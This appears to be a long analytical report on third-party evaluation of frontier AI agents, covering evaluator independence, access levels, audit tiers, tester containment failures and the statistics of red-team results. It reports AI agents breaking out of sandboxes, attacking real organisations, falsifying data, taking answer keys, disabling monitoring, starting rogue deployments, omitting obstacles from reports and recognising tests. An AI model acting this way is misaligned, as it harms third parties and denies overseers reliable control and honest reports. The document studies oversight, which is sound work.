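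The sharpest disagreement is over who controls what evaluators publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed editorial independence. Two people told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It lets evaluators it has already worked with decide what to publish, but reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by firms that are new to it. OpenAI said it wants to redact confidential information and does not seek to approve the full text.

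On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms show one possible compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which would at least show readers where the gaps are. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

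| Evaluator | Who pays | Other business with the developer | Who sets the scope | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | The developer | They are its employees | The developer | The developer |
| Paid contractor, such as Irregular | The developer | Hopes for further contracts | The developer and contractor, by contract | The contractor, but some contracts require the developer's consent for confidential material |
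| Non-profit, such as METR | Its own funders | No paid work, but free use of products | Both, within the access the developer grants | The non-profit, usually after the developer's comments and redactions |
| Government institute, such as AISI | Taxpayers | None | The institute, within the access the developer grants | The institute or its government |
| Accenture, embedded at Anthropic | Anthropic | A joint business group and a large software deployment | Still under discussion | Anthropic can approve reports by firms new to it |

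Access looks like a harder problem than funding, although funding gets most of the attention in this debate. Tech Policy Press published a proposal in 2025 for frontier AI companies to pay into a common fund for assessments, so that an evaluator's income would not depend on one client's goodwill. It cites Enron, the energy company whose collapse showed what can happen when an auditor depends on its client. But a common fund would not have given SecureBio its 20 days or freed METR from worrying about the next invitation. Those changes would require a right of access for evaluators, and someone other than the developer to choose who gets it.

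Until then, a sensible arrangement uses several of these testers. The developer's staff have to do the daily checks because nobody else can. An outsider who does not need the developer's money should test the staff's work, and a government institute is the natural choice to run tests that need secret information. The embedded non-profits come closest to combining knowledge with financial independence, but they have only just begun.

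### Accenture's appointment at Anthropic

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, six days after Amodei promised to bring such evaluators in. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the red-teaming of models and the testing of their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity.

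Anthropic will fund the work directly. It was open about the problem with this arrangement, and thinks the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that neither source exists yet.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic is harder to excuse. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. The deal gave tens of thousands of Accenture's developers access to Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and was the tool's largest deployment up to then. The companies also develop products together for banks, hospitals and governments. A finding that Claude cannot be kept within its limits would therefore damage something Accenture sells. An outsider would have trouble telling if Faculty's evaluators softened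 a report, though none of this shows that they would. According to NPR, the companies' press releases on the appointment did not address the conflict.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator "meaningfully independent". The number of signatories, who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, later passed 200. AFP quotes three of their minimum conditions. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, and the evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business with them" and accept no reward that depends on its findings. The signatories also want evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

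Accenture fails the condition on other business on any ordinary reading. Anthropic's direct funding does not necessarily break the condition on rewards, because a fixed fee is the same whatever the evaluator finds. The signatories were evidently more worried about a large side business than about a fixed fee for the evaluation. I expect most readers would agree, since an evaluator can survive losing one fee more easily than losing a whole line of products.

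There is still a case for Accenture. A large consulting firm depends less on any one AI developer than a small contractor does, and it can supply more people than a non-profit can. The deal is also not exclusive, since Anthropic plans to bring in other evaluators and Accenture will work with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic has also been talking to METR about having METR take part with its own funding. If an evaluator without commercial ties examined the same systems and published separately, readers could compare the two reports.

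### Testing the testers

An independent tester can fail to contain an agent, and its mistakes can affect every developer that hires it. A fault at Irregular affected Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta because all three used it as a tester. Meta confirmed that its evaluator's misconfiguration had given the model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness at another company. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to a single problem in one test scenario, according to a column in SC Media.

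No developer paid AISI, and its sandbox held, but it was too slow to revisit an old decision to allow internet access.

The two failures call for different checks. Before each run at Irregular, somebody could have tried to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and confirmed that the fictional targets did not share names with real websites. AISI would have passed the first check because it intended the connection to be open. It needed somebody to decide again whether that connection was still acceptable with a stronger model, preferably somebody who was not waiting for the results. It also needed somebody to watch the agents during the run.

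Evaluators should also record how they configured each run. The SC Media column proposes a dated entry with the version of the test environment, the network rules actually in force, the list of targets, the model and its safeguards, and a reference to the stored evidence. If an evaluator learns in September that one version of its environment had an open connection between March and June, it can use these records to look up every run on that version and send each client a list. Otherwise, clients have to search their own transcripts, as Anthropic did, and may miss an incident.

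Records help only if the evaluator is required to use them. Contracts usually require a tester to report problems in the client's own project. The column argues that this duty should be tied to the test environment instead, so that a tester who finds a serious fault during one client's test must warn every client whose runs used the same configuration. Clients should also be entitled to have their old runs checked for that fault.

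That recheck should cover test scores as well as intrusions. When the US firm Frontier Security tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, a network rule meant for software maintenance left GitHub reachable. The model downloaded the answer key from there instead of solving the task, according to ComplexDiscovery. Scores for any other models tested under the same rule may also be invalid.

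Evaluators should have their security checked too, particularly once they hold a developer's secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

It is less clear who should carry out these checks. In October about 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards for organisations that develop or test models with advanced hacking skills. They want such models cut off from outside networks at first. Isolating them would have prevented the Irregular and AISI incidents, but testers would learn little about how an agent behaves on real websites. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to Reuters, but even then someone would have to inspect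 the engineering.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on audits of companies rather than tests of their agents.

Illinois goes furthest among the states, with SB 315 requiring annual independent audits from 2028. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore follow it and pass.

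In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which establishes standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. He also asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most advanced developers and define an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Registration makes it easier to identify an auditor, but it does not by itself remove a conflict of interest.

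The EU's AI Act recommends but does not require that large developers use outside evaluators, according to NPR. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories do commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.

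The US federal government has a voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the accord contains no details of how the reviews should work and no enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding". A company could fulfil the pledge with an evaluator that is external but meets none of the other conditions in the researchers' letter.

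In June 2026, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would have CAISI license verification organisations and require frontier developers to hire one for regular audits. Unlike auditors under the Illinois law, these organisations would also judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate. The draft would block state laws on AI development for three years, which divided safety advocates. In July the pair introduced the FRONTIER Act, which also relies on verification organisations. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom helped draft it, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could start "rubber-stamping" to keep their clients. The risk of losing a licence would give them a reason not to, although each developer would still hire its own auditor.

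### Too few evaluators

Some developers may use the exemption in the EU's code for those that cannot find an evaluator. Freedman estimates that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Much of the expertise also moves to AI developers. Hashim notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the typical salary of a US professor in economics, philosophy or political science, and that access to unreleased systems may attract outside experts even more than the pay.

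Strict rules on independence make the shortage worse in the short run. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy and has worked on AI evaluations for the government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with those they assess. A ban on any past connection would exclude many of them. The researchers' letter is more practical, because its quoted conditions concern ownership, current business and pay. A rule against working at two developers at once would do more harm, since it would divide an already small group among the companies and stop them from comparing the companies' sandboxes.

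Evaluators have begun to receive more money. METR has new funding, and the for-profit evaluator Vals AI raised $40 million in August and grew from eight to about 30 employees during the year. But training people takes longer than raising funds, and Illinois's first audits are due in 2028.

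## How much access does an outside evaluator need?

The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim it has to check. Any customer can test whether a purchasing agent orders chairs when asked only for their price. But an outsider would have to search a developer's records to check its claim that none of its agents has ever left a sandbox. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually settle access in private contracts, and that the public rarely sees the terms. Two evaluations described as independent can therefore rest on very different evidence.

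### What each kind of access can answer

An evaluator can test the public product without permission to see whether the agent customers use stays within its task. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a product's safeguards can hide what the model could do without them. Limits on the number of requests may also leave the evaluator with too few runs for a statistically sound result, and this testing can't begin until the developer has released the model.

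An evaluator can test what an agent could do if its safeguards failed by running it with them turned off. The developer may also supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse requests. In both cases, the evaluator still only sends tasks and reads the outputs, which researchers call black-box access.

Reasoning records help evaluators tell whether an agent failed a task because it was unable to do it or because it refused. They can also show what the agent took into account. In the Irregular tests, Claude Opus 4.7 acknowledged in its reasoning that its target was real, which no network log could have shown. Anthropic later withdrew claims it had based on such reasoning, so these records are useful evidence but not proof.

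Some evaluators also get access to the model's internals. Grey-box access covers some of these, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers all of them and also lets the evaluator retrain the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest using internals to investigate whether a model deliberately does badly on tests, which its answers alone may not reveal.

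With access to internal logs and monitoring alerts, an evaluator can check what agents have already done in the developer's own work and whether anyone responded. For example, Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police sat in Anthropic's records for 72 days, and an outside test of the same model would almost certainly not have uncovered it.

Training data and records of training runs can help show whether training taught an agent to misbehave. METR has proposed that investigators run automated searches over training data to see how often similar incidents occurred during training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A more thorough study would remove part of the data and measure the effect on the model's behaviour. This might settle whether OpenAI's research model learned during training to look for openings like those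 it used against Hugging Face.

Staff interviews show whether people follow the written procedures. A log could record that in June OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting a test continue, but an evaluator would have to ask them why they gave that advice and whether they felt free to stop the test.

A short deadline can make any of this access much less useful. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model and repeat any that go wrong.

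The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might suit a minor update, while grey-box access might suit a model with much greater abilities. They would consider white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced developers. The audits combine tests of models with checks on the developer's practices. A level describes how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusion, so a high-level audit could still find that a developer's safeguards are poor.

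| Level | Duration | What auditors examine | Example of a conclusion | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, with black-box access to several versions, reasoning records, and safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | In three weeks, they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
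| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | One or more systems, with grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; past incidents; interviews across departments | They reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system or decision in the company, with white-box access to all models and continuous monitoring | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
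| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new ways of evading checks |

In January 2026 the authors placed the best current practice at AAL-1, where auditors accept most of what the company tells them without verifying it. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

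They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, that AAL-2 would cost $1 million or more, and that the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They call these estimates very uncertain. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and so have an interest in more auditing.

For containment, the most important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2, because auditors start to look beyond a single system. An accurate audit of a company's best-known model can still mislead readers about the company, which may be running riskier models internally. The paper calls this mistake "portfolio blindness". For example, an AAL-1 audit of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 could have been accurate without covering the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

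An AAL-2 auditor would have asked OpenAI about previous incidents, but OpenAI might not have mentioned the events of May, because nobody there was treating them as a control incident. The auditor would then have had to find them in a sample of the logs.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR tried out deep access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, and published its first Frontier Risk Report in May. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could deliberately cause serious harm, and whether they might try.

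All four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored agents. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article from secureainow, says Google reported using AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code" and OpenAI described it as embedded in its daily research. Anthropic gave more access than the others by having a METR researcher work inside the company on a three-week test of its monitoring system, as part of the pilot.

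Some of what METR learned would have been very hard to infer from the models' answers. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR used information about how the companies had designed their models to establish that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. This makes the models' reasoning records much more informative, because a model that could work through a hard plan silently might leave no sign of it in those records.

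METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR published, but they "had no editorial control", according to a METR summary in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission). It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

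METR says this access let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. The bound applied only to the agents of early 2026, and METR warned that more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months. It wants to repeat these company-wide assessments periodically, instead of only assessing each model at its public release.

The report also includes 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 came from METR's own tests of models the companies had shared, 24 came from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. In 25 of the 44, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone or tried to avoid detection.

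These figures do not show how often agents misbehave. METR found cheating in more than 100 solutions from its own tests and chose the 18 cases from among them because they were interesting. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. That may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others. METR also used Claude Opus 4.7 to help score the severity of the incidents, although seven of them involved that model.

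Only two of the 44 incidents came from what the companies told METR privately. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that the companies did not report or did not catch. Anthropic missed at least one such incident, the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6. It did not discover the break-in until August, so it could not have told METR about it in March. If METR had been free to search the transcripts, it might have found the break-in, though Anthropic's own first search missed it. A right to search records is therefore more useful to an evaluator than a right to ask about known incidents.

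The pilot seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR examined the companies' models and how the companies used agents, but it had about two months to cover four companies and relied heavily on information they provided.

METR has since had deeper access at Anthropic. For a report in November on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, it analysed internal data covering about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In October, Anthropic also gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

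### Why developers limit access

Developers want to protect trade secrets, and even limited access can expose them. An evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design, according to Charnock and colleagues. Evaluators who work with several developers could also unintentionally pass on what they have learned.

Anthropic gave a further reason when it removed material from METR's November report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that details of what was speeding up the company's research were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This argument has some merit, but it also serves Anthropic's interest in keeping an advantage over its rivals.

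One objection to giving outside evaluators more access is the security risk. Someone who stole access to a model without safeguards could use it to prepare a cyberattack, and evaluators have had security failures. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole its key to public models in March 2026 and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, METR accidentally left some sensitive model data reachable through a public website, and an outside researcher pointed out the flaw. METR believes no attacker got to the data, and it has since hired a security lead. Developers can reasonably ask for strong security before they share an unreleased model, but they have also failed to secure their own tests.

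User privacy is a good reason to restrict logs of customers' conversations, and privacy law limits access to some datasets. Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold records of internal tests and training runs, where most of the known incidents of 2026 took place.

Access also takes up staff time, because employees have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest having one employee coordinate the work and using standard terms, so that each evaluation does not need a new negotiation.

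### How evaluators can protect secrets

Evaluators can work on the developer's premises. METR and Redwood Research did this in July and August when they tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Their two researchers had an escort and used OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises", according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Companies negotiating a merger use a similar arrangement, in which a separate "clean team" reads the confidential files and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

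Evaluators can also restrict access among their own staff. METR (2026) explained in February that only its researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see the model's outputs, and that they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Its staff also avoid confirming that they lack access to a model, because that would help outsiders guess which ones they can access.

Technical tools such as secure enclaves could reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a protected area of hardware where an evaluator can run tests without seeing the developer's secrets or revealing the tests to the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

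These measures protect information during the work, but the developer and evaluator still have to agree on what the public can read afterwards. The evaluator can publish a redaction statement, which tells readers whether the developer removed anything important. METR and Redwood included one in their Hugging Face report, as reposted by beSpacific (2026). They could not do the same for their test of OpenAI's monitoring because they had agreed not to disclose the redactions independently. OpenAI received a 61-page report from that test, while the public got a broad summary.

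Readers of a redaction statement learn that information is missing but still can't examine it. METR told readers in November that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

A confidential annex would let at least a few outsiders check the full report. The evaluator publishes a shortened version and gives the full report to people who can act on it. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full reports to company boards and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Another evaluator can also read the full report and comment publicly on what the shortened version omits. METR (2026) did this in March, when it reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on sabotage risk from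 Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in the public version.

An annex is most useful when someone outside the company receives it. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability METR and Redwood found that affected its production safeguards, but the two evaluators had not verified the fixes. A regulator with the full 61 pages could ask OpenAI to demonstrate the fixes.

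## What can an independent red-team test establish?

An evaluator with good access can run an agent thousands of times and try to make it exceed its limits. One confirmed failure proves that the agent can fail in that way, but no number of runs without a failure can prove that it will never fail.

An independent evaluator has less reason than the developer to play down a failure, but 100 runs without a failure have the same statistical weight whether a non-profit or the developer conducts them.

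### What a clean result rules out

Clean runs can still put a ceiling on how often an agent fails. Suppose it fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance that n runs all come out clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

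Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, at least one failure would have turned up more than 95% of the time.

If the purchasing agent handles 100 price requests without buying anything, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. A company that sends it 1,000 price requests a week could then get 30 unwanted orders. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without an unwanted order.

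Few evaluators can afford 300,000 runs of a long task. In a December 2026 test of hacking skills, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 300,000 runs would cost about $50 million.

With too few runs, a tester may miss a rare failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research in which Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

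### The failure rates behind the July incidents

When a test produces failures, the evaluator can estimate a range for the true rate. In July, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of UK AISI's 122 runs. AISI reports that 43 of the runs used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of Sol's unsanctioned actions occurred in one run, so the other nine runs with failures used Mythos 5.

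The table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the standard Clopper–Pearson exact method. If someone repeated the test many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent.

| Runs | Failures | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models: 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |
| AISI, Mythos 5: 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
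| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol: 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| AISI, the other five models: 44 | 0 | 0% | Below about 7% (rule of three) |
| Anthropic's July review: 141,006 | 3 cases | 2.1 per 100,000 | 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000 |

The test gives only a rough estimate of each model's failure rate. Sol failed once, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 1,400 and 1 in 7. Mythos 5 looks worse than Sol, because if both had the same true rate, a split at least this uneven would come up only about once in 50 comparisons. The other five models had no failures, but they averaged only about nine runs each, which is too few to rule out even a 25% failure rate.

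Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI listed belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 independent failures. The agent had decided to get its code into an open-source project, and the fake identities, messages and edited posts followed from that decision.

Even the 10 runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. A failure in one run made failures in later runs more likely, so the intervals are too narrow.

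Statisticians can correct for this with an effective sample size. If runs come in groups of m, and the correlation between two runs in a group is ρ, n runs carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose an evaluator gets 300,000 clean runs by repeating each of 100 tasks 3,000 times. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.01, those runs carry about as much information as 9,700 independent ones, and the ceiling rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,200. Evaluators usually learn more by adding new tasks than by repeating old ones.

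### Why AISI's and Anthropic's rates cannot be compared

AISI's failure rate was nearly 4,000 times the rate from Anthropic's review, but AISI counted runs, while Anthropic's rate of about 2 in 100,000 is based on the three cases that SC Media and others cite. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, so the three cases involved at least six runs, or about 4 in 100,000.

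The agents also did not have the same opportunity to reach anyone. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Anthropic's total covers all the cyber test runs it reviewed, and presumably many of them had no open connection. Including those runs lowers the rate without showing that the agents behaved any better.

AISI and Anthropic also searched their test runs differently. AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading of 122 runs. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search more than a thousand times as many, and the agent missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's figure therefore measures discovered cases per test run, not how likely Claude is to attack a real company when it has the chance.

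### How a rare failure becomes an expected one

Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 can lead to failures in practice, because developers run agents on a very large scale. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. At 1 in 100,000, that chance is about 1% in 1,000 runs and 63% in 100,000 runs. In a million runs it is above 99.99%, and the developer should expect about ten failures. Anthropic's scan in September covered roughly 481 million transcripts, so a million runs is not a large number for a leading developer.

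OpenAI reports that before releasing Astra, it had the model continue, in simulation, 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the results (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags.

The monitor flagged no tasks at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the true rate of such flags is probably below 1 in 18,000 for tasks like these. That limit still allows for more than 50 flags per million tasks, and it covers only behaviour that the monitor can recognise.

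### Differences between a test and ordinary use

These calculations apply to other uses of the agent only if those uses resemble the test, and red-team testers choose unusual conditions. If a failure happens once in 100,000 ordinary tasks, a tester who runs 500 such tasks will almost certainly miss it. The tester can see enough failures to study by choosing tasks on which agents are likely to fail, but the failure rate on those tasks doesn't show how often the agent fails in everyday work.

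Switching off safeguards is one such choice. OpenAI ran its models on awkward office tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to stop and ask the user. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without the policy and 7.4% with it. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3% with the policy. A company with a purchasing agent needs the figures for the version it will use. The figures without safeguards are more relevant to a developer's internal research, where agents may run without them.

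Faults in a task can also produce failures. For example, some of AISI's July prompts contained a mistake that made the challenge look impossible. According to OpenAI, the prompt also listed the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet.

The agents' actions were still failures, because a good agent gives up on an impossible task. But an evaluator should not assume that the same failure rate applies to tasks the agent can solve. AISI has since added checks that its tasks are solvable by the intended route. Running a solvable and an unsolvable version of each task would show how much the impossibility contributes to the failure rate.

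A result can also go out of date when the model or the software around it changes. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, and customers received a slightly different one. The later GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like its predecessor on most of OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to OpenAI's findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If a company gives its purchasing agent a second payment card or access to email, the earlier test no longer covers everything the agent can do.

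### When testers don't try hard enough

A clean result may mean only that the tester did not find the right approach. Drawing out what a model can do, by giving it better tools, more time or clearer instructions, is called elicitation. If evaluators do this badly, they underestimate the model.

The same applies to tests of the security around an agent. In July 2025 the US government's CAISI tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer. Its team found two flaws and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. After further analysis, the team combined the flaws with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). If CAISI had stopped after its first analysis, it would have underestimated the danger.

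Results from 2026 show that a reassuring finding can quickly lose its value. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the contractor's medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

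In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

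A calculation similar to the rule of three applies to perfect scores. After 12 successes in 12 independent runs, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate on that network is at least 78%. But the network had weaknesses that a real one might not have. A configuration error let the models start further inside it than AISI intended, and no security team was watching for intruders. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also notes that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect public use.

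AISI considers its results a minimum, because the models might have done better with better tools or a larger budget. But the faulty starting point made the network easier to defeat, so the results could also be too high. Repeating the test more times would not correct either problem.

OpenAI also ran a supervised assessment in which Astra escaped a web browser's sandbox after 29 hours. Investigators then found that the tested version lacked some of the protections in the official release, but Gooding reports that Astra adapted its attack to that release in another 12 hours. Browser sandboxes differ from the ones that contain agents during tests, but the result is a good reason to test agent sandboxes against current models and to repeat the tests whenever a stronger model arrives.

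### When a model recognises the test

Statistics are of little help if an agent behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose an agent recognises every test and stays within its limits only then. Even if an evaluator collected 300,000 clean runs, the ceiling of 1 failure in 100,000 runs would apply only to the agent's behaviour during tests.

Researchers usually measure test recognition by searching a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. When Apollo set the models to reason at length, it found such signs in 41.1% of Astra's runs and 27.7% of the older GPT-5.5's. At Astra's maximum reasoning setting, the rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how Astra behaves in general, because Astra so often suspected a test and Apollo had three days for testing.

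Models are less likely to recognize a test when it is more realistic. In OpenAI's simulation based on employees' coding tasks, Astra showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. In the original records of real work, the figure was 0.76%. OpenAI also asked another model to tell the simulated records from the real ones. It mistook Astra's simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected for a perfect simulation.

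Evaluators can address this by leaving out the runs in which the model mentioned a test. When OpenAI did so, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. This suggests that openly expressed suspicion does not explain Astra's better score, but Astra may have recognised other tests without saying so.

That possibility matters more now because newer models have more control over what they write in their reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports on a test in which OpenAI told models to change their reasoning in specified ways. On medium-length reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. Published rates of test recognition are therefore best read as minimums. OpenAI also saw more signs of recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

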